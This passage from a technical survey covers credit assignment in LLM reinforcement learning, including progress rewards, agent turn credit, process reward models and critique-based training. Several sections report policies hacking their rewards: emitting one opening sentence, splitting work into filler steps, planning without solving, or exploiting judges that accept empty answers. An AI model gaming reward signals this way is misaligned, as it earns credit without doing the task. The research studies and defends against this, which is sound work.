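The guarantee allows the potential to depend on the state and, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes, on time. In tasks that end, the final potential must not depend on what the policy did, so it is usually set to zero. Otherwise, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows, a term for the last state stays in the total when training cuts attempts off at a fixed length, as token limits do. An attempt that ran out of tokens at a potential of 0.9 would keep a bonus of +0.4 without having given an answer. The theorem also covers only the best possible policy, not the one that a limited training run reaches.

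Potential-based shaping is closely related to the value critic. If a step gets credit for all the added rewards from that point on, they sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, which is a baseline. In this strict form, shaping can reduce noise but can't make the policy prefer one step to another. Methods meant to favour particular steps give each one credit only for its own change in value, and so lose the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

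### Progress rewards

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, give credit of this kind. They measure a step's progress as the change in the chance of success for a second policy, the *prover*, which takes over from that point. The credit for step $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the chance that the policy $\pi$ succeeds after the step, $A^{\mu}$ is the change in the prover's chance, and $\alpha$ is a weight. A useful step can earn credit even in an attempt that fails.

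The prover has to differ from the policy, because an ordinary update already accounts for the policy's changes in value, on average. It also can't be so weak that it fails from every partial attempt, or so strong that it succeeds from every one. One way to build a prover is to let the policy try $K$ times and keep the best attempt, which succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of success in a single try. Suppose a step raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3. With four tries, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.76, a larger increase than the policy's. With 32 tries, it rises only from 0.97 to almost 1. In search experiments with a small Gemma model, four tries worked better than two or 32.

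Policies rewarded for the prover's value instead of its progress failed in a different way, by producing only restatements of the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a restatement, so the restatement gets a high value.

Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict progress and used it in reinforcement learning on maths problems. Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters ended up more than 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy in about one-sixth as many training iterations. That count leaves out the attempts needed to train the network. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, so a weak model can help train a stronger one. (Other researchers use similar estimates to label the steps on which they train process reward models.)

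### Reward models read as value functions

Standard reward model training uses only the model's output at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) also trains the outputs at earlier tokens to predict the final score. One extra loss term pulls the score at each token towards the final score, and another pulls it towards the score at the next token. These match the two standard ways of training a value critic, but the target is the model's own final score, so the method needs no extra labels.

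With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy at picking the better of two responses from their first halves rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on full responses stayed about the same. For the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), half-response accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 63.5%. Using one such network as both reward model and critic in PPO cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19% without lowering the quality of the policy.

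However, the intermediate scores only approximate the expected final score. They are also based on how responses in the training data continue, but the policy changes during training. Even an accurate prediction of the final score is only as useful as the reward model that produces that score.

### Agents with many tool calls

An agent that searches the web or edits software may take dozens of turns before it earns a reward. Zhang (2026), in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites software agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Restarting is harder here because returning the transcript to the model doesn't restore the files, web pages or databases the agent was using. If the agent deleted a file at turn 3, the continuations need an environment where that file is missing. Zhang proves that text histories and rewards alone are sometimes not enough to determine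 whether an action helped or hurt. Most methods for agents therefore estimate the value of a turn with a proxy that takes less computation.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure how predictable the correct answer has become. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript, and the training code computes the average log-probability per token that the copy gives the correct answer. The negative of this figure, plus a small constant, is the remaining gap $d_k$. The credit for the next turn is

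$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A search that cuts the gap from 4 to 2 receives a credit of 0.69. Repeating the search receives 0, and opening a misleading page that widens the gap from 2 to 3 receives −0.41. TRACE averages each turn's credit with that of the next two turns, so a search can get credit for a page the agent opens afterwards. It then adds the result to the GRPO advantage, so even a group in which every attempt fails can produce an update.

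After a successful attempt, Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, puts the outcome in the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. Actions that score high get extra credit. In theory, each score should be compared with the action's probability before the outcome was known, but HCAPO compares it with the average for the attempt. An action that was always the obvious choice may therefore get extra credit even if it did little for the outcome. If failed attempts earn zero, the method also can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within them.

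*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the advantages of turns using the agent's own citations, without estimating values. The agent regularly summarises its history and cites the turns that provided important evidence. The training code looks for similar cited turns in the other attempts at the same task. If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a turn, the code multiplies its advantage by a larger weight. In the opposite case, it strengthens the penalty. Turns cited in both kinds of attempt get no boost.

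| Method and model | Benchmark | Plain GRPO | With turn credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRACE, Qwen3 4B | BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| TRACE, Qwen3 30B | BrowseComp-Plus | 36.4% | 42.6% |
| HCAPO, Qwen2.5 7B | WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| HCAPO, Qwen2.5 7B | ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| Self-Credit, Qwen3 8B | BrowseComp-Plus, 83 questions | 27.7% | 40.6% |
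| Self-Credit, Qwen3 32B | BrowseComp-Plus, 83 questions | 33.3% | 47.0% |

The gains are consistent, but some of the comparisons are loose. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model in TRACE scored 7.2%, so ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement. Tao and colleagues ran each ablation only once, and giving too much weight to the turn credit reduced the score to 31.1%. HCAPO's GRPO figures are identical to those in an earlier paper, so they may not come from a side-by-side test. Self-Credit also benefits from its summaries. At 32 billion parameters, it beat the strongest rival, which also manages its history, by 5.6 points, or about five of the 83 questions. When Yin and colleagues replaced the agent's citations with random ones, accuracy at that size fell from 47.0% to 38.6%, so the choice of turns does seem to matter.

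*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more direct evidence of this. Its method mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for single steps, and relies more on step credit when the agent's response was unusually improbable. With this method, a small Qwen model succeeded on 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mix, 85.9% for whole-attempt credit alone and 84.6% for step credit alone. Shuffling the mixing weights among the steps of each attempt lowered the result to 88.5%. However, each figure comes from one trained model at its best checkpoint.

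### When the final reward is wrong

A value estimate predicts the reward the verifier will give, whether or not the verifier is right. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, regardless of what else the attempts contain. If a step lowers the true chance of success from 0.75 to 0.25, the measured value falls from 0.70 to 0.30. The measured drop is the true drop multiplied by Youden's index, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it is too small but has the right sign.

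A systematic error can reverse the sign of a step's credit. Suppose a judge accepts empty answers, and a step lowers the true chance of success from 0.3 to 0.1 but leads half of all continuations to end in an empty answer. The measured value then rises from 0.3 to 0.6. More continuations or a better critic would only make the wrong estimate more precise, and giving credit to single steps would reinforce the step that begins the exploit.

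An attempt that hits the length limit usually counts as a failure, even if it was close to a right answer. Some developers leave such attempts out of training, but *EasyPPO* warns that leaving them out of the critic's updates can distort what the critic learns. A critic trained only on finished attempts can't learn that a long, wandering attempt is likely to hit the limit.

A critic's errors do the most harm when its predictions replace the reward altogether, because the policy then learns to maximise the errors too. When the critic is only a baseline, its errors mostly add noise. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took a policy and its critic from an ordinary PPO run on maths problems, froze the critic, calibrated it, and continued training with the critic's predictions as the only reward. The policy at first did better than one that still had the verifier, then lost the gain.

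## Scoring individual steps

A *process reward model*, or PRM, scores each step of an attempt. It resembles a value critic, but developers usually train it in advance on labeled steps and then use its scores as rewards. A label can record whether the step is correct or whether it makes success more likely. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a PRM should judge correctness and that value models should estimate the chance of success. Developers have nevertheless trained many PRMs on estimates of that chance.

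### Correct steps and useful steps

Suppose the task is to add up the first 20 odd numbers. One attempt begins "The first odd number is 1", which is correct but barely changes the chance of success. Another attempt states that the last of the 20 numbers is 41, when it is actually 39. If the policy then uses the fact that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, it still gets the right answer, 400. A PRM that judges correctness should give the first statement a high score and the second a low one, while a PRM that measures the change in the chance of success should score both near zero.

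Both kinds of score have weaknesses as rewards. A policy rewarded for correct steps can write true statements that don't help solve the problem, while one rewarded for the chance of success can earn credit for an unjustified guess if the guess is right.

### Where the labels come from

The best-known set of step labels, PRM800K, comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark the steps of solutions to maths problems. Human labelling is expensive, and *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) points out that PRM800K's 800,000 labels cover only 12,000 problems. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that early work mainly used PRMs to choose among finished solutions, not to train the policy.

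Math-Shepherd (2023) replaced human annotators with Monte Carlo estimation, labelling each step by how many continuations from it reached the right answer. It then used the scores of the resulting process reward model as rewards in PPO. A later method, OmegaPRM, needs fewer continuations because it uses binary search to find the first error. If continuations from the halfway point still reach the right answer, the error probably comes later. Each check halves the steps left to search, so a 32-step solution needs about five checks instead of 32.

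A judge can also label each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. Rahman and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They then labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Labels from a judge that saw the answer key made slightly worse training data than the majority-vote labels. They explain that a judge with the key tends to approve flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and to reject sound steps when it is wrong.

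Other methods use nothing but final outcomes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes PRIME, which rewards single tokens and keeps updating its PRM while the policy trains. Methods of this kind compare two language models, one that learns from outcomes and a frozen reference copy. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

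where $\pi_\phi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give the token, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training raises the sum of these rewards for right attempts and lowers it for wrong ones, so tokens that are typical of right attempts earn more. Nobody has to label a step, but Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, note that such methods still rely heavily on checked answers.

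*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets explicit step labels from outcomes. A language model marks every step of an attempt and then predicts whether the whole attempt is right. It is rewarded only for the prediction. If careful marking leads to better predictions, training should improve the marks too.

Programs can also label steps, at least where a formal language exists for them. Zheng and colleagues describe FOVER, which finds errors with formal verification tools such as the proof assistant Isabelle.

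### Noise in the labels

Zhang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team compared three of these sources. They trained PRMs on each and tested them on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 maths solutions in which experts marked the first error, if any. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracies on solutions with and without an error. The last column shows how often a policy's answer was right when the PRM chose the best of eight attempts.

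| Source of step labels | Training samples | First error (F1) | Best of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restarts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Restarts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, on the Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was by far the best at detecting errors, although it had the smallest dataset. The gap was largest on hard problems. On olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, it found 30% of the errors and accepted 86% of the correct solutions, while the PRM trained on the team's restarts found 12% and accepted 54%. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on restarts did slightly better.

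Restarts give noisy step labels. One rule that Zhang and colleagues tried counts a step as correct if any of eight continuations reaches the right answer. If the policy recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, this rule labels the step correct with probability $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$. On a hard problem, where continuations from a correct step succeed only 5% of the time, all eight fail with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, and the step is labeled incorrect. More continuations would make the estimate of the chance of success more precise, but that chance doesn't measure whether the step is correct.

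Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the solutions for which the restarts and the judge placed the error at the same step, about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the restarts, and about as good as one trained on the judge's full set of labels. Yes-or-no labels worked far better on the filtered data than labels giving the share of successful continuations, though the choice made little difference on the unfiltered data.

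The PRMs ranked almost in reverse when used to choose the best of eight attempts, and none beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. This test rewards a PRM for recognising right answers, even when the steps leading to them are flawed. Zhang and colleagues found that many PRMs often gave their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer. Such a PRM can help choose an attempt, but it is of little use for assigning credit to the steps before the answer.

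### From step scores to a reward

GRPO needs a single number for each attempt, so step scores have to be combined unless the algorithm gives each step its own advantage. Suppose a PRM gives four steps the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The policy then adds three filler steps, such as checks of things already established, and each scores 0.9:

| Rule | Four steps | With three filler steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
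| Sum | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the scores measure correctness, the minimum makes sense, because one wrong step invalidates a solution. If they measure the chance of success, the last score already reflects the earlier steps. The sum doesn't make sense for either kind of score, and filler nearly doubles it here.

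Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, give a general formula for the effect on the mean. Adding $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar u$ to $k$ steps with an average of $\bar r$ changes the mean by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r)$$

which is positive whenever the filler scores above average. Adding steps can never raise the minimum. The policy can still raise it by rewriting the worst step in a way that the PRM likes better, and the minimum is no help if the PRM gives every wrong step a high score.

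### After DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave up on them. Cheng and colleagues cite the R1 report, which lists PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt, on the risk of reward hacking. They trace much of this risk to the way reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that point on. The four steps in the example therefore get 2.9, 2.0, 1.1 and 0.9 before a baseline is subtracted. The good steps before the mistake get the most credit, and adding steps increases the credit.

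In one attempt from the paper's training runs, three planning steps scored well, but the six solution steps contained several errors. Assigning credit by summing the step rewards made the policy more likely to produce the planning steps and less likely to produce the faulty solution steps. As this repeated over many updates, the policy learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing, so the credits in the example become 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. They implement this by reweighting the scores before the usual sum:

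$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Lower-scoring steps get more weight, and the constant $T$ controls how sharply the weight rises as the score falls. With $T = 0.1$, the step that scored 0.2 has 99.7% of the weight.

The experiments used three Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and a PRM trained on PRM800K. Training on the sum of the step rewards collapsed almost immediately. Training on the minimum reached about the same performance as training on checked answers in 30% as many training steps, though that comparison leaves out the compute used by the PRM and the human labelling it needed. Some reward hacking remained, including policies that wrote their whole answer as one step or as none. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems reduced the hacking further and produced the best model, which averaged 53.3% accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

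PRMs have also changed since R1. The one that Rahman and colleagues trained writes out its reasoning about each step, marks the step as correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. When they used only this verdict as the reward, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on the answer key. With a PRM that didn't write out its reasoning, the policy averaged 44.1%, about the same as with the answer key. The policy trained on the reasoning PRM's verdict did better than the one trained on the answer key on all six benchmarks, though its lead on each of the two AIME benchmarks was only one problem.

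Rahman and colleagues then tried three ways of adding the step marks to the verdict:

- The reward was 60% verdict and 40% share of correct steps. This did worst of all, because the policy split simple operations into many small steps. If one step in four is wrong, the share is 0.75. If the policy spreads the correct part over 19 steps, the share is 0.95.
- Each step earned a reward divided by the number of steps. This did about as well as the verdict alone (41.2% against 41.1% on three of the benchmarks). In runs without an extra penalty, the policy put its entire solution into a single step.
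- The verdict's advantage applied only to steps whose marks agreed with it, meaning correct steps in accepted attempts and incorrect steps in rejected ones. This helped, raising accuracy to 44.0%, but without a penalty it also led the policy to write far too many steps. The PRM then struggled with the long solutions and marked few steps as incorrect.

The policy determines what counts as a step, so it can exploit any scoring formula that depends on the number of steps.

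### Two PRMs that failed in different ways

Checking answers limits how far a policy can drift towards whatever a PRM scores highly. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used a PRM as the only reward. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using two open PRMs in separate runs. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, so the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen's PRM, which Zhang and colleagues released, is designed to find the first error, so the reward was its lowest step score.

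| PRM | Reward during training | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen, 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | One opening sentence |

(The abstract merges the two runs into a single result, a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.)

When the policy was trained with Qwen's PRM, its entire output became "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A PRM that scores steps by whether they contain errors gives this sentence a perfect score, even though it makes no progress toward a solution. A reward based on the change in the probability of success would have been close to zero. Using the minimum step score didn't help either, because the output has no bad step.

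Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork PRM was rewarding by rewording the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain from training, or 43%. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but it is hardly evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy had barely changed.

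This was a harsh test because AIME problems are very hard for such a small policy. The policy produced few correct attempts for either PRM to reinforce, and it could raise its reward far more easily by writing text that the PRM scored highly than by solving the problems. The same PRMs might do less harm with a stronger policy or easier problems.

Tests on fixed solutions gave little warning about style. Rewording ordinary solutions or changing their length moved the average score of Qwen's PRM and of a larger Skywork PRM by at most 0.04. The trained policy's solutions, however, came from a search for whatever raised the score, and rewording them cost four times as much. (The comparison is loose, because the training run used the smaller Skywork PRM.)

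Both PRMs responded less consistently to changes in logic. When the numbers in the question changed but the solution stayed the same, the average score fell by 0.85 for Qwen's PRM and 0.45 for Skywork's. When the solution contained an unfounded assumption, it fell by 0.78 and 0.15. When the solution belonged to a different question, it fell by 0.32 for Qwen's and only 0.20 for Skywork's. These averages don't support Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that Skywork's PRM detects such mismatches and Qwen's mostly doesn't. In a further test, text optimised to raise the score of flawed solutions was very effective on the small Skywork PRM but had little or no effect on the two larger PRMs.

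### Using the PRM only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* limits the damage a PRM can do by ignoring it whenever the answer check gives different scores to attempts at the same problem. This still leaves many problems for the PRM to score. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 46% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 83% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH.

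In these groups, each step's credit is the sum of the PRM's scores for that step and all later ones. VeriGate turns these credits into advantages with GRPO's formula, applied to all the steps in the group. These are the average accuracies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks after training on MATH:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Answer check (plain GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Answer check (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% |
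| Product of step scores | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The rule about when to consult the PRM matters more than how the step scores are used. Both kinds of PRM reward did worse than plain GRPO without the rule and better with it. The results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter model. A policy trained on the product of step scores didn't beat plain GRPO on any of the six benchmarks, while VeriGate raised the average from 42.0% to 43.6%.

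These gains are modest. VeriGate finished only 1.2 points ahead of Dr. GRPO, which doesn't use a PRM, and more than two-thirds of its lead over plain GRPO came from one benchmark, AMC. (The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark, which gives the large jump on AMC a lot of weight.)

VeriGate also relies on the PRM for the problems where PRMs are weakest. On DAPO-MATH, the PRM gave many correct attempts low scores, whereas on easier problems its scores matched correctness fairly well. A check with a second PRM, from Math-Shepherd, suggests that training with VeriGate exploits these weaknesses less than training directly on the product does. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained on the product scored 0.51 with the PRM used in training and 0.03 with the second PRM. VeriGate's policy scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. But both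 policies solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so the better step scores hadn't led to more correct answers.

VeriGate's use of a sum for credit may also be a problem. Its normalisation cancels any shift or rescaling that applies equally to all the credits in a group, but not the extra credit that one attempt gets by being longer than the others.

### Programs that check the reasoning

A program can score reasoning steps without a learned PRM's bias toward style if the attempt contains claims the program can check. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this verifiable process supervision and test it mainly on chess. They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 worked examples in a fixed format. For each of three candidate moves, the model gives whether it captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue, and the chance of winning. During reinforcement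 learning, a program extracts these claims by their position in the text and compares them with the rules of chess or with analysis from Stockfish, a chess engine. The score for the claims is added to the reward for the chosen move.

Claims about captures are much easier to get right than claims about the chance of winning, so Kim and colleagues shifted weight during training towards the kinds of claim the policy still got wrong. The change made little difference for a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, but for one fine-tuned on a million, it cut the average error in the win rates from 22.0 to 18.7 percentage points.

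A smaller experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A program checked each piece of arithmetic and whether the final answer matched the reasoning.

| Measure | Fine-tuning only | Then outcome reward | Then outcome and claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess: best move chosen | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Chess: average error in claimed win rate | 31 points | 45 points | 22 points |
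| Chess: chosen move is the one rated best in the analysis | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| GSM8K: right answer | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| GSM8K: correct arithmetic | 63.8% | 65.8% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K: answer matches the reasoning | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

The chess figures are for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A Llama model of the same size did even worse with the outcome reward alone. In nearly 70% of positions, it chose a move other than the one it had rated best in its own analysis.

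Checking the claims barely improved the accuracy of the answers, but it kept the written reasoning accurate and consistent with the answer, which matters if people will read or rely on it. Some of the improvement in the reasoning is unsurprising, because the measures in the table are close to what training rewarded. But three language-model judges also preferred the reasoning, rating it 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.6 for an equally accurate policy trained only on outcomes. That policy hadn't learned the fixed format, which probably explains part of the difference.

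*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports a similar result for Qwen2.5 models on reasoning puzzles. It measures how much the written reasoning affects the model's answer, and whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Training on outcomes raised accuracy but didn't reliably improve either measure. Adding both measures to the reward improved both without changing accuracy.

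The method can be used in only a few subjects, because few have a program that can evaluate an arbitrary intermediate claim the way Stockfish can evaluate any chess position. A claim can also pass every check and still contribute nothing to the answer, as in the example of the odd numbers.

### Step scores for agents

The work of agents that use tools divides naturally into steps, such as a search or a run of some code, and each step returns a result that a PRM can take into account. A database query may run without an error but fetch the wrong table, so here too a step can be correct without being useful. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes StepTool, which has a language model score both how well the agent called the tool and how much the call contributed to the task.

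Developers of these PRMs combine several sources of labels. According to the survey by Zheng and colleagues, CodePRM gets its step labels for programming tasks by running the code and searching over alternative continuations. Web-Shepherd, a PRM for web-browsing agents, combines human oversight with automatic checks. GUI-Shepherd, for agents that use graphical interfaces, uses labels from people and GPT models.

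*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) used step scores to train an agent for data analysis. The agent scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two data-analysis benchmarks. Both scores were higher than those of a version trained only on outcomes. The outcome-only version stopped improving after about 200 training steps, and by then its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, had dropped to about 0.12. With step rewards, the agent's entropy stayed near 0.18 and its reward kept rising. The share of tasks solved at least once in three tries also rose only with step rewards, which suggests that they helped the agent keep exploring different approaches.

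## Written critiques as a training signal

A step score can show where an attempt went wrong, but not what the mistake was. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques, one calling a response correct but repetitive and the other calling a different response short but full of typos. A judge might turn both critiques into a reward of 0.8. Training would then treat the two responses alike, although the first needs cutting and the second needs proofreading.

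A critique model is a language model that writes such comments. Ordinary programs also produce written feedback, such as an error message or a list of failed tests. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) arrange training methods by how much of this text they keep, from those that use the whole critique to those that reduce it to one number.

### Training on the revision

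One way to use a critique is to show it to the policy and let it try again, but users want a good answer the first time, before anyone has written a critique. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts mostly improved the second one. They therefore also train the policy to produce the revised answer from the original question alone.

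This requires a different baseline, so Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first attempts instead of the average reward of the revisions. Suppose the policy gets two of eight first attempts right and, after reading the critiques, gets all eight revisions right. The baseline is 0.25, so each revision has an advantage of +0.75. If the baseline were the average reward of the revisions, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them.

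They also leave out a correction needed to make the update unbiased. The policy writes the revisions after reading the critique, so the correction would weight each revision by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. That ratio is a product over all the tokens, which makes it very unstable. If every token in a 500-token answer were 1% less probable without the critique, the ratio would be $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$. Dropping the ratio biases the update, but in their tests this worked better than keeping it, even when they clipped it.

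The second method trains the policy to predict critiques of its own attempts, alongside reinforcement learning. The policy can then learn from every critique of a failed attempt, even if it never succeeds at the task. After training, it can also critique its own drafts, though the improvement levels off after a few rounds.

The policy in these experiments was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. The table shows scores on the first attempt, without any critique:

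| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
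| LitBench (stories, graded 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are large on two of the puzzles and modest on maths. On Binary Matrix, ordinary training over two attempts did almost as well as the new methods, so it can sometimes improve the first attempt too.

The content of the critiques mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced them with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, training on revisions did clearly worse. However, the critic was about 30 times as large as the policy, so the critiques may have passed on some of the critic's knowledge. A critic the same size as the policy might help much less.

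### Rescoring the original attempt

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback without generating a second answer. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), adds the feedback to the prompt and has the same model recompute the probabilities of the tokens in its original attempt. The advantage of a token $v$ at position $t$ is the change in its log-probability:

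$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to that point. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but in SDPO each token has its own. The formula also applies to tokens that the policy could have written and didn't. Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of the token the policy wrote from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of an alternative from 0.05 to 0.6. The first token gets an advantage of −1.10 and the alternative gets +2.48, so the update also moves the policy towards a specific correction. (To save memory, the software does this only for the 100 most probable tokens at each position and lumps the rest together.)

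In one example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." The recomputed probabilities change mainly at the end of the range, where the function needs to stop one number earlier. The model can locate the error even though the feedback contains no corrected code.

Training changes only the probabilities computed without the feedback. If it also changed those computed with the feedback, the model could close the gap by learning to ignore the feedback. The model that does the rescoring also has to change slowly. When the latest version of the policy always did the rescoring, training eventually diverged, and accuracy on programming problems never rose above 36.1%. Keeping the rescoring model close to the original model raised the best accuracy to 50.6%.

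The main experiment used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% and reached 48.8% with SDPO, compared with 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO also matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The feedback came from half of the tests and the final score from all of them. Training and scoring apparently used the same problems, so these figures may not carry over to new ones.

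Error messages account for only part of the gain. If another attempt at the same problem has succeeded, SDPO can include it in the feedback as a sample solution. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with the program's output alone, 42.6% with sample solutions alone and 48.3% with both. The output alone did about as well as GRPO, though GRPO's run was longer. Hübotter and colleagues also averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so every token in an attempt got the same advantage. This version still beat GRPO, which suggests that the extra information helps even without assigning credit to individual tokens.

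Feedback is most valuable when every attempt fails, because GRPO then has nothing to learn from. Hübotter and colleagues ran SDPO separately on nine very hard problems, updating the model after each batch of failed attempts. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases. Repeated sampling from the original model managed 41.5%, and a long conversation in which the model could read its earlier feedback managed 35.6%. (They had left out problems that none of the three methods solved.)

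SDPO helps less when the model is weak. It did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the rescoring model is not trained to interpret feedback and has to rely on the ability it already has.

Strong models don't always benefit either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to a 120-billion-parameter model on tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU code. The model scored 26.3% with execution feedback and 30.4% without it. The version with feedback scored lower in all three runs, though scores varied much more between runs than between the two versions. For a model of that size, the error messages may add no new information.

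### Corrections and full solutions

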